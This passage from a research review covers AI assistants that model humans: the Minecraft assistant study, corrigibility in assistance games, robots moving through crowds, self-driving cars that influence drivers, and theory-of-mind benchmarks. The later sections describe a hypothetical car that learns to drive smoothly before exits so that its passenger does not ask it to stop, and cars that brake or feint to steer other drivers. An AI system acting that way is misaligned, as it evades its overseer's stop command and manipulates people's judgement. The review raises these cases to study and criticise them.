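| Imitator, helped games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitator, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
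| Combined, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| Combined, helped games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| Combined, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

A cross entropy of 12.23 means that the PPO model typically gave the user's actual next action a probability of about one in 200,000. Spreading its probability evenly over 20,000 actions would have produced a better score of 9.9. A house can be built efficiently in many different orders, and training a model only to be efficient doesn't teach it which of them people use.

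The best imitator typically gave a person's next action a probability of 15%, which is good for a game with so many options. But it built much more slowly than people did. Laidlaw and colleagues think its small errors accumulated, as often happens when imitators drift into situations that the recordings don't cover. The combined models predicted single actions slightly less well but built at close to human speed, partly because the researchers tuned how strongly the search followed the imitator. With other settings, a combined model built 36% or 60% of the house in five minutes.

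They then trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The combined models produced the best assistants and the reward maximisers produced the worst. An imitator was the best predictor of single actions, so the quality of an assistant did not depend only on how accurately its human model predicted the next action. The researchers used the combined model trained on all the games for the remaining tests.

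None of the eight models represents what the user believes. She can see both the blueprint and the blocks, so she has little opportunity to be wrong about either.

### Results with real people

In the main study, sixteen people each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. They then built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained by imitation, in random order. This last assistant had learned first from 10,000 simulated games with the plans removed, and then from the human helper's recorded moves.

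On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. The imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine recorded games of a helper, so its low rating is weak evidence of what imitation could achieve with plenty of data. The study didn't include an assistant trained on people's ratings, which is how developers usually train chatbots.

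In a further comparison, using simulated users, predicting the user's next action wasn't enough to make an assistant useful. One assistant worked like autocomplete, acting only when it was confident about what the user would do next. It reduced the number of actions the user took from 245 to 240, while the AssistanceZero assistant reduced it to 179. Ellis and colleagues suggest a similar use for their own method outside programming, in an assistant that takes over whatever the user would predictably do. In Minecraft, at least, an assistant helps more by working on a different part of the house from the one the user is about to build.

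### Correcting the assistant by breaking a block

Participants were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant responded to corrections. Laidlaw and colleagues describe one game in which it had built the stone walls one block too high. When the user broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others, although nobody had programmed it to respond this way.

Bayes' rule shows why it makes sense. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the walls should be four blocks high and a 0.2 chance that they should be three. It expects the user to break a block in the top row with probability 0.3 if the row is wrong, and with probability 0.01 if it is right. After she breaks one, the probability that the row is wrong is

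(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.88,

and it pays to break the rest. If the assistant thought that she broke correct blocks by accident 10% of the time, the probability would rise only to 0.43, and it would leave the row standing.

This gives the user some control, since she can redirect the assistant by continuing her work. But she has no command that stops it, and the assistant treats her corrections only as evidence about the plan, as in the off-switch game. A fixed rule against replacing any block the user has broken would give her the final say over that block without requiring the assistant to model her, but it wouldn't cover the rest of the row.

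Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which the wrong human model makes correction impossible. A person and a robot take turns to build one of two four-block shapes, and only the person knows which. After the first two blocks, the shape she wants needs a block at the side next. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that she chooses her moves as if she were building alone. A block at the side is then the only sensible move for the first shape, but one of two equally good moves for the second. If the robot gave the first shape a probability of b beforehand, it now gives it

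2b / (1 + b).

With b at 0.3, this is 0.46, so the robot still rates the wrong shape as more likely and completes it by putting a block on top. If she puts a block on top herself, the robot completes the wrong shape by adding one at the side. Whenever the robot initially gives the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, she cannot stop the robot from completing it.

The remedy is a richer model of her, in which she knows the robot is watching and picks moves to show it what she wants. If she wanted the second shape, she would put a block on top, because that move would make her goal clear. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in games where one move can reveal the goal like this, she can steer the robot to any goal, regardless of what it believed at the start. They call such a robot corrigible, but they mean only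 that she can change its goal, and their example has no off switch.

### Lessons from a shared kitchen

Experiments with the cooking game Overcooked are a major part of the case for fitting models of humans to real behaviour. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that programs that had practised only against other programs could beat experts at games like Go because an opponent's mistakes only help the program. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if the program's plan depended on her playing perfectly.

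In the researchers' version of Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers trained some agents to play with copies of themselves and others to play with a model that imitated human players. They fitted this model to about eight recorded games per kitchen. They then paired the agents with 60 people in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the best of the others in the remaining two.

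The agents that had practised with copies of themselves acted as if people shared their habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited beside it while their partner filled the bottom one. In another, which was ring-shaped, they would walk in only one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people's ability to learn an agent's habits explains why the human model made less difference with real people than in simulation. The score doesn't show whether the person or the agent adapted.

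A slightly wrong model of a partner could also seriously harm performance. In one test, a planning program calculated its moves from a prediction of its partner's moves. It did well when it had an exact copy of the simulated partner's policy. When it relied instead on an imitator fitted to different recordings of the same game, the pair got stuck in loops.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a different kind of error. An agent had practised with a varied group of partners who were all trying to maximise the score, so its model covered many styles of play but not partners with preferences of their own. When it met a partner who wanted to make tomato soup, it ignored what she was doing and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

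More recent work suggests that good teamwork may not require data from people. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that practice in many different kitchens might force agents to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a generator that can produce about 10^17 kitchens. Its agent practised only with itself, but when paired with real people, it scored higher than agents trained with a varied group of partners. People also rated it the most cooperative agent in the study.

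In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play a harder version of Overcooked, and improve each program by running it with copies of itself. In one kitchen, conventionally trained agents scored 172 with copies of themselves but only 36 with agents from a separate training run. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196 respectively. Some of the programs contain code that models how a partner will respond, which the language models wrote without recordings of people playing. In Overcooked, the researchers tested the programs only with each other.

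These results weaken the case for human data when both players already know the goal, such as serving soup. In the Minecraft game, the assistant can learn which house the user wants only from her behaviour, so general skill at cooperating can't replace a model of how her behaviour relates to the house she wants.

### From blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to apply their approach to language models. Chat messages replace the Minecraft actions, and a description of the user's task, which the assistant can't see, replaces the blueprint. A second language model plays the user, and a third reads the task description and judges whether the assistant completed the task. The judge would still give a low score to an assistant that only convinced the simulated user it had succeeded.

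Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in much this way and varied only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what real users had written to chatbots. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned model to the untrained one 58% of the time. Using a larger simulator produced a better assistant when the simulator was fine-tuned, but brought no significant improvement when it was only told to play a user.

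A likely reason is that role-playing models are too easy to help. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that they write simple, direct messages and cooperate more than real users do, which makes assistants look better than they are. The role-playing models resemble the reward maximisers in Minecraft, which were good at the task but poor at predicting people.

AssistanceZero's search doesn't carry over directly to conversation, because nobody can list every possible sentence or wish. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a short lookahead. A language model proposes a few things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to each candidate question and estimates how much better the assistant could do after hearing it. The assistant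 asks only if the improvement is worth the trouble of answering.

Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that the user wants oat milk in her porridge. Getting this right scores 1, getting it wrong scores 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1. Asking then has an expected score of 0.9 and going ahead has 0.6, so the assistant asks. If she can correct a mistake afterwards for a deduction of 0.15, going ahead has an expected score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.94, so the assistant starts cooking. In a simulated kitchen where each user had hidden preferences, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences. An assistant specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

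The assistant therefore asks fewer questions when it predicts that the user will correct its mistakes. Her control over it depends partly on this prediction, because it will ask too few questions if it overestimates how carefully she checks its work. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the method reasonably robust to errors in its user model, but they tested it only with simulated users.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for an assistant that sees only what the person does over many rounds of a game. Over time, the pair's average score approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would score. But the proof specifies a learning algorithm for both the person and the assistant, and real users won't necessarily follow theirs.

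## Robots and cars that must anticipate how people react to them

The Minecraft assistant predicts the person it works for. A self-driving car also has to predict people who have no authority over it, because whether it can safely follow its passenger's instructions often depends on what other drivers do next.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, uses the order "Please stop the car!" to illustrate four kinds of control. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, such as on the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger is looking for a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

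A car under explicit control doesn't need to model anyone. Under aligned control it must model what the passenger means, and under delegated control what is good for her. Implicit control requires neither, but *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes it as literal obedience with a safety layer of common sense, and on a motorway much of that common sense concerns the drivers behind the car.

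Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, with another car 40 metres behind it at the same speed. If the front car brakes as hard as it can, at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 56 metres. The driver behind travels 45 metres in the 1.5 seconds she takes to react, then needs another 56 metres to stop. She needs 101 metres in total but has only 96, the 40-metre gap plus the front car's stopping distance. If the front car brakes at 2 metres per second squared instead, it takes 225 metres to stop and she has plenty of room. To choose between the two, the car has to predict how quickly she will react, but not what she wants or believes. Its designers could instead set a fixed limit on braking, but then they would have made the prediction themselves.

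Yampolskiy finds none of the four kinds of control satisfactory. People who stay in charge can give contradictory or malicious orders, and if the AI takes charge, people have lost control. But his argument concerns a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he accepts that some kinds of control may be possible in certain situations. For a car, implicit control looks like a reasonable compromise, since the passenger can tell the car to stop and let it choose where.

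But her order now works only as well as the car's predictions. A car in the middle lane that puts safety first may never reach the hard shoulder if it predicts that nobody will let it across. *Position* (2026) argues that AI safety requires effective controllability, which it treats as separate from alignment. A system may behave as people prefer in ordinary use and still fail to obey a stop signal.

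### The freezing robot problem

Robots in crowds have the same difficulty, which Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, named the freezing robot problem. When a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Part of the cause is uncertainty. If each of ten pedestrians has a 0.2 chance of getting in the way of a given path, and the robot treats them as independent, the chance that the path stays clear is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even perfect predictions of where each person is going don't solve the problem if the planner has no model of how people and robots cooperate. If four people are walking side by side towards the robot along a corridor, a forecast that extends their present paths leaves no gap, though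 in practice two of them would move apart to let the robot through.

The planner has left out the robot's own effect on the crowd. To include it, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, predict everyone's path at once, treating the robot as one more member of the crowd. Each combination of paths gets a weight of

ψ × p(robot's path) × p(first person's path) × p(second person's path) × …,

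where each p is the probability of that path considered alone. The factor ψ is the product, over every pair and every moment, of

1 − α exp(−d / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model rules out near-collisions. The robot finds the combination with the greatest weight, takes the first step of its own path in that combination, and then repeats the calculation with new observations.

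For example, a robot meets a person in a doorway. Considered separately, the person walks straight on with probability 0.8 and steps aside with probability 0.2, while the robot goes ahead with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. The most likely combination is a collision, at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If ψ is 0.01 for a collision and 1 otherwise, multiplying by ψ reduces that weight to about 0.007. The combination with the greatest weight, 0.18, is now the one where the robot goes ahead and the person steps aside, so the robot goes ahead. Its prediction rests on the general assumption that people and robots both avoid collisions, not on evidence that this particular person is polite.

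### Lunchtime in a university cafeteria

Trautman and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria, where a wheeled robot had to travel six metres through the lunchtime crowd. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other, an operator stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe.

| Planner | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately, with several possible destinations | 63% of 126 |
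| Predicts everyone jointly, with one destination each | 28% of 89 |
| Predicts everyone jointly, with several possible destinations | 19% of 108 |

The first planner had a richer model of where people were going than the second, but was more than twice as likely to fail. It assumed people would not react to the robot, so it looked for routes that didn't require anyone to make way and kept close to the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough. A much simpler planner, which only moved forward when the way was clear, had no unsafe runs but could not get through crowds denser than about 0.55 people per square metre. Six people who steered the robot by remote control had no unsafe runs either. The best joint planner was nearly as fast as they were through most crowds, but clearly not as safe.

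The robot could rely on people to make way only if they noticed it. At first it was a low base with a camera and a laptop, and diners hardly saw it in a crowd. The researchers gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat, and people responded well. An operator stayed within a few metres during every run and probably affected how the crowd behaved.

The operator's emergency stop did not depend on the robot's model, and stopping was harmless because the robot moved at walking pace or slower. A car that stops on a motorway is a danger, so letting it freeze does not solve the freezing robot problem there.

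### Planning around a driver's response

The cafeteria robot expects people to make way, but it doesn't compare how they would respond to each of its possible moves. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that does. For every manoeuvre the car might make, it works out what the driver beside it would do in response, and it chooses the manoeuvre that turns out best once she has responded. As Sadigh and colleagues write it,

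u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)),

where x is the current situation, u_R is the car's sequence of actions and R_R is the car's reward. The inner term, u_H*, is the driver's predicted response, which is approximately the sequence of actions that maximises her own reward, R_H, given what the car does. One optimisation therefore sits inside another.

The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, staying in lane and keeping clear of other cars. The researchers estimated the weights from recorded driving using inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding the reward that best explains people's actions.

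Suppose the car is about to change lanes. Merging ahead of the driver is worth 10 to it, merging behind her is worth 4, and a collision is worth −1,000. A planner that treats her as a moving obstacle predicts that she will hold her speed and that merging ahead would cause a collision, so it merges behind. A planner that models her response takes into account that braking is worth −2 to her and a collision is worth −500. It predicts that she will brake, so it merges ahead.

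The same calculation produced other behaviours that nobody had programmed. The car blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third. At a junction, it reversed slightly to get the other driver to go first. The planner chose this move only because it predicted that the other driver would proceed if the car backed away. It did not represent signalling, though a human driver might make the same move as a signal. The user study suggested that the car could change real people's driving in the ways it planned. A later journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, reports that such a planner was also more efficient than one that treated people as moving obstacles.

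The efficiency depends on the driver seeing the car. In the lane-change example, let q be the probability that she is looking at her phone and doesn't brake. Merging ahead is then worth 10(1 − q) − 1,000q, which is less than 4 once q exceeds about 0.6%, or one driver in 170. The car can't use an average model of drivers to determine whether a particular driver is looking at her phone.

*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh et al., 2016) describes an autonomous car that tests whether a human driver is attentive. The car edges into the driver's lane or brakes lightly in front of them, because attentive and distracted drivers react differently. Its planner adds a reward for reducing uncertainty about the driver, measured by entropy. If the car begins with even odds that the driver is attentive, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the driver's reaction raises that probability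 to 0.9, the uncertainty falls by 0.53 bits, to 0.47.

In the study, eight people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some runs they paid attention to the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. The car identified whether drivers were attentive or distracted significantly more accurately when it probed them than when it only watched. After edging towards a distracted driver, it returned to its own lane. The study doesn't show how drivers would feel about being tested like this in traffic, and the researchers note that a cautious driver might become more aggressive in response.

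### Losing confidence in a prediction

Probing helps when the car's model represents what is uncertain, but a harder problem arises when the model cannot explain a person's behaviour. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small drone sharing a room with someone who is walking to a known spot. She steps around spilt coffee that the drone's model doesn't include, and if the drone still predicts that she will walk straight on, it may fly dangerously close to her.

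Fisac and colleagues' drone uses the noisy-rationality model from the off-switch game. It predicts that a person will choose an action with probability proportional to exp(cQ), where Q is how well the action serves the goal the drone attributes to her. The larger c is, the more reliably she takes the best action. Fisac and colleagues treat c as a measure of how good the drone's model is, whereas researchers usually treat it as a measure of how rational the person is. The drone updates c after every step she takes.

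Imagine that the drone considers two values of c equally likely. With the high value, she goes straight on with probability 0.96 and in each of four other directions with probability 0.01. With the low value, all five directions have probability 0.2. She then steps to the left. The probability of the high value falls to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2) = 0.05,

so the drone now expects her to go almost anywhere and gives her more room. If she takes two steps straight towards her goal after that, the probability recovers to about 0.54, and the drone can fly closer again. It never has to work out that there was coffee on the floor.

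The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, which had to keep its estimated collision risk below 1%. When the walkers avoided a spill, the drone that adjusted its confidence almost always kept a safe distance. Drones with a fixed confidence, whether high or low, came closer to the walker and took longer to reach their destination. When people headed for a destination the drone didn't know about, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adjusting drone was several seconds faster. When people walked to the expected spot, adjusting the confidence made little difference.

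The planner applies the 1% limit to the riskiest single moment of a flight, not to the flight as a whole. A path with ten separate moments of 0.9% risk each would therefore pass, although its total risk could be close to 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is optimistic, and rely on the drone replanning as it gets new information.

The new interpretation of c matters for control as well as for safety. In the off-switch game, a robot that sees its owner do something it can't explain may conclude that she makes a lot of mistakes, which weakens its reason to defer to her. The drone instead treats the surprise as evidence that its own model is wrong, and becomes more cautious. A household robot that did the same would treat an unexpected press of the off switch as a sign that it had misunderstood something. Its designers would still have to make sure that this caution led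 it to stop.

The drone's model also assumes that the walker doesn't react to the drone. This makes sense for one person in a room, because the drone should stay out of that person's way. In a crowd, it would bring back the freezing robot problem, and falling confidence would make the problem worse by widening the area that each person might enter. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies a similar method to a robot avoiding a human-driven car. As confidence falls, the method widens the range of steering and acceleration it allows for from the driver. At the extreme, it would allow for everything she could physically do, which the paper describes as too conservative.

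A car on a motorway needs both methods. To reach the hard shoulder, it has to predict that another driver will make room, and it has to abandon that prediction quickly if they don't. The car that returned to its lane beside a distracted driver did something like this.

### Who may tell a driverless car to stop

Most of this research measures how well a machine gets past other people. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) also evaluates what the encounter is like for them. Participants in a driving simulator merged with an automated car and, as a baseline, with other human drivers. The study recorded whether the merge succeeded, how safe participants felt, how hard they had to work, and how aggressive or predictable the other vehicle seemed.

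None of these measures would show whether the car obeys instructions. *Position* recommends that evaluations also report whether people can stop, override, redirect, constrain and audit a system. It accepts that such control can have drawbacks, including unnecessary human intervention. For a driverless car, these tests would have to cover several people who may give it orders, including the passenger, a remote operator and a police officer directing traffic.

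The officer makes the test harder because she oversees the car only while it is at her junction. Her raised palm means "stop", but a pedestrian's may mean "thank you", so the car has to work out who is entitled to direct it and what that person means. If the officer waves it through a red light, it also has to judge whether drivers on the other road have seen her. A remote stop command needs no such interpretation, though the car must still carry it out safely.

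### Is this manipulation?

When a self-driving car merges ahead of an attentive driver, she sees it, understands what it is doing and brakes because she doesn't want a crash. The car relies on her judgement, whereas manipulation would bypass or impair it. She could still object that the car left her no good alternative, which makes the manoeuvre a form of pressure. Human drivers put the same pressure on one another whenever they edge into a queue.

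Cars that plan in this way can still put unfair pressure on other drivers. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that they are becoming more aggressive, and proposes adding courtesy to what they optimise. In the earlier example, if the car counted the driver's losses equally with its own, merging ahead would be worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the car would still go first. If her loss from braking were more than 6, perhaps because she was driving a loaded lorry, the car would merge behind her. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) also objects to cars that maximise only their own reward, since people often slow down to let others in.

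Courtesy limits how much the car may inconvenience a driver, but not how it influences her, and some methods are closer to manipulation than merging is. In a simulation described in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car first tests how fast the driver behind it wants to go. If she wants to go faster than a set limit, such as 23 metres per second, the car slows down beside a gap in the other lane, and she moves into the gap. She probably thinks the car is just slow, and doesn't know that it braked to make her change lanes. The manoeuvre might work just as well if she knew, since she would still want to get past. But braking to test a driver's attention gives her a false reason to suspect a hazard, and it is hardest on distracted drivers, who have the least chance to use their judgement.

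The influence can also extend to people who never see the car. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes routing many automated cars so that human drivers, each looking for the quickest route, spread out and reduce congestion. In tests, this greatly reduced travel times. The drivers still use their own judgement and do avoid delays, but someone else has arranged the traffic they are responding to, and they cannot refuse.

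The planner predicts how the driver will respond to the car's actions, but it doesn't distinguish between informing, pressuring and fooling her. To keep the calculation manageable, Sadigh and colleagues assume that the driver already knows what the car will do over the next few moments. Under this assumption, the planner would find no benefit in a feint, such as drifting left before turning right, because the driver would already know that the car was about to turn right.

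A more realistic model of a person would include what she expects the car to do. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes robots that use such models to move in ways that reveal their aims. A car could use the same model to predict when a feint would work. It could also model its passenger. If the car's reward depended on finishing the trip, and its model included the chance that the passenger would say "stop", it might learn to drive most smoothly just before each exit, so that she didn't think of asking.

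## Tests of whether machines can infer beliefs and foresee reactions

To drive most smoothly just before each exit, a car would have to predict what its passenger notices and how she interprets it. The planners in the previous section mostly assumed that drivers had seen the car. A machine that predicts people from what they believe needs a theory of mind. Researchers have built one in two main ways, by reasoning backwards from a person's actions and by learning from many examples of behaviour. Language models have picked up some of this ability from text, though nobody designed them for it.

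### Reasoning backwards from an action

Bayesian inverse planning starts from a model of how a person would act if she had a given goal and given beliefs. The machine watches what she does and uses Bayes' rule to find the goals and beliefs that make it reasonable. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum described action understanding as inverse planning in 2009, and Cuzzolin calls the Bayesian approach the mainstream way of handling uncertainty in theory of mind. In the version in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), a person with goal g and belief b takes action a with probability proportional to

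exp(−βQ),

where Q is the estimated cost of reaching the goal after that action if the world is as she believes it to be. The larger β is, the more reliably she takes the cheapest route. This is the noisy-rationality model from the off-switch game with her beliefs added. For a single action, and a goal and belief that are independent beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(g, b | a) ∝ P(g) × P(b) × P(a | g, b).

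Suppose the household robot has a remote off switch. Its owner left the remote in the hall, and the robot moved it to the kitchen while tidying. She gets up from the sofa. The robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to her wanting the remote and 0.7 to her wanting tea, and the kettle is in the kitchen. It also assigns 0.8 to her believing that the remote is still in the hall and 0.2 to her having seen the robot move it. Going straight to the right room takes her 1 unit of effort, and trying the wrong room first takes 3. With a β of 1, there is therefore a 0.88 probability that she heads for the room where she expects to find what she wants. She then walks into the hall.

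| What she wants | Where she thinks the remote is | Probability before | Chance of walking into the hall | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Hall | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Remote | Kitchen | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Tea | Either | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The probability that she wants the remote has risen from 0.3 to 0.72, and the robot can also infer that she is probably looking in the wrong place. If the robot had assumed she knew where everything was, the probability would have stayed at 0.3, because the remote and the kettle are both in the kitchen and a walk into the hall would be equally unlikely whichever she wanted.

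The method needs a list of possible goals and beliefs, which newer systems get from a language model instead of a person. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, compare several of these systems on MMToM-QA, which has 600 questions about what people believe and want as they do things around a house. An early system that combined inverse planning with a language model scored 56.2%. AutoToM, which builds a model of the person and revises it as it goes, scored 83.0%, about the same as humans (82.5%). On MuMa-ToM, which tests understanding of several people who act and talk, AutoToM scored 81.4%, below the human score of 93.5%.

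### Learning from past behaviour

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) expected that writing such models by hand would become unmanageable as agents and their tasks grew more complex. Their neural network, ToMnet, learns to predict agents by watching many of them. One part condenses what an agent did in earlier episodes into a few numbers that describe its character. Another does the same for the current episode, to capture the agent's state of mind. A third part combines these with the present situation to predict what the agent will do next.

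In their simplest experiment, each agent moved up, down, left or right or stayed put, with fixed probabilities of its own. Some populations consisted of creatures of habit, nearly all of which had one favourite move, while in others the agents varied their moves. If an agent has gone left on all n occasions so far, the best estimate of the chance that it will go left again is

(α + n) / (5α + n),

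where α is small for creatures of habit. The researchers' most extreme populations had an α of 0.01 and 3. The chance of a move to the left starts at 0.2 in both, and a single such move raises it to 0.96 in the first population but only to 0.25 in the second. ToMnet came close to these ideal predictions without anyone giving it the formula. It predicted less well when it met agents from a population it had not trained on, much as a robot used to people with fixed routines would read too much into one evening with a new owner.

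ToMnet could also infer an agent's goal. If an agent had made a long detour to reach an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek out the orange object again from anywhere on a new grid. It predicted that an agent that had taken the nearest object would go to the nearest object again next time.

The false-belief experiment used agents that could see only the 5 × 5 squares around them. Each had to step on a star before going to its favourite object. When it reached the star, the objects on the grid sometimes swapped places. If the agent could see the swap, it became much less likely to turn back to where its favourite had been. If the swap happened out of view, it turned back as if nothing had moved, like Sally going to her basket. ToMnet was given the whole grid, including the swap, and it predicted both reactions in agents it had not been trained on, even when its training had included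 no swaps.

It is unclear whether ToMnet represents beliefs. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a replication that attributes the success of a ToMnet variant to patterns familiar from training, since about a tenth of its training data showed false beliefs. That can't explain the original result from training without swaps. But a network could also get those predictions right without representing beliefs, by learning that changes more than two squares away don't affect an agent's next move. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained another version to report what the agents believed, which required the agents' own reports of their beliefs at every step. They doubted that the method would scale, because people reveal much less.

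ToMnet only observed other agents. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) puts a similar predictor inside an agent that has to cooperate with strangers. It illustrates the difficulty with a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number. Each pair that practises together invents its own code, so the letter B may mean 2 to one Alice and 3 to another. Bob learns the right answer after each of the 16 rounds, so he could work out a new Alice's code. But a single Bob trained with many Alices tends to settle on one way of playing that works moderately well with most of them.

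For the cooking game Overcooked, Ni and colleagues trained ten simulated partners, grouped those that worked well together, and trained a specialist cook for each group. When their agent meets a new partner, a predictor estimates what the partner intends to do next, such as fetching an onion, and identifies the group it most resembles. The agent then switches to that group's specialist. It scored at least as well as a single all-round cook in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the room.

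All the partners were programs. The agent also did nearly as well when the predictor used button presses instead of intentions, so the gain seems to come mainly from recognising a partner's style of play. That may be enough for making soup together, but the agent can't infer from it what a partner believes or how the partner would react to its actions.

### Language models and false-belief stories

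Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that newer language models solved many of the classic false-belief stories. Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that trivial changes to such stories could make models fail. For instance, if Anne's box were made of glass, Sally would see the marble when she came back, but a model that had only learned the usual plot would still predict that she would look in the basket.

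Newer models have largely overcome this on simple stories. One test in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* asked OpenAI models how likely a character was to look for an object in each of several containers. Adults who know where the object really is tend to let that knowledge influence their answer. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief, whether or not it was given the true location. GPT-4o, an older model, gave that container 43% when it wasn't given the true location and about 77% when it was, which is hard to explain as any kind of reasoning about beliefs.

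Longer stories are harder, but the difficulty does not always come from inferring what the characters think. Yi and colleagues had a language model translate each story into a list of events. An ordinary program then worked out from the list where everything was and who had seen or heard what, and the model used this record to answer the question. GPT-4o's score rose from 61.4% to 88.3% on MMToM-QA and from 41.8% to 88.8% on MuMa-ToM. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these tests mostly because they fail to keep track of such details.

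The program improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers about goals but not about beliefs. On MMToM-QA, the model answered 51.5% of the questions about goals correctly without the program and 89.0% with it. Its score on questions about beliefs was 93.3% without the program and 92.7% with it. So the model could already tell what people believed, but it misjudged what they wanted because it lost track of what they had done. A household robot could use the same kind of program if its cameras and microphones captured what its owner saw and heard.

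The researchers inspected 40 of GPT-4o's remaining mistakes and found that in 27 of them the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct record. In one, Karen opened a microwave, saw crisps inside and left them there, and the model inferred that she had been looking for crisps.

Letting models reason at length before they answer has greatly improved their performance in mathematics and programming. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also helps them infer mental states, using nine models and three tests. On ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, the reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts in every pairing. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 81.8%, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) puts human level at 85.4%. On ToMATO, which uses conversations, the reasoning models lost every pairing, though sometimes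 narrowly.

Two models did worse when they reasoned more on HiToM, a test that asks about beliefs nested up to four deep (such as where Anne thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks the marble is). o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 69.3% as the researchers raised its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest. A small Qwen model scored 48.1% when it reasoned freely and 70.6% when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and made it answer.

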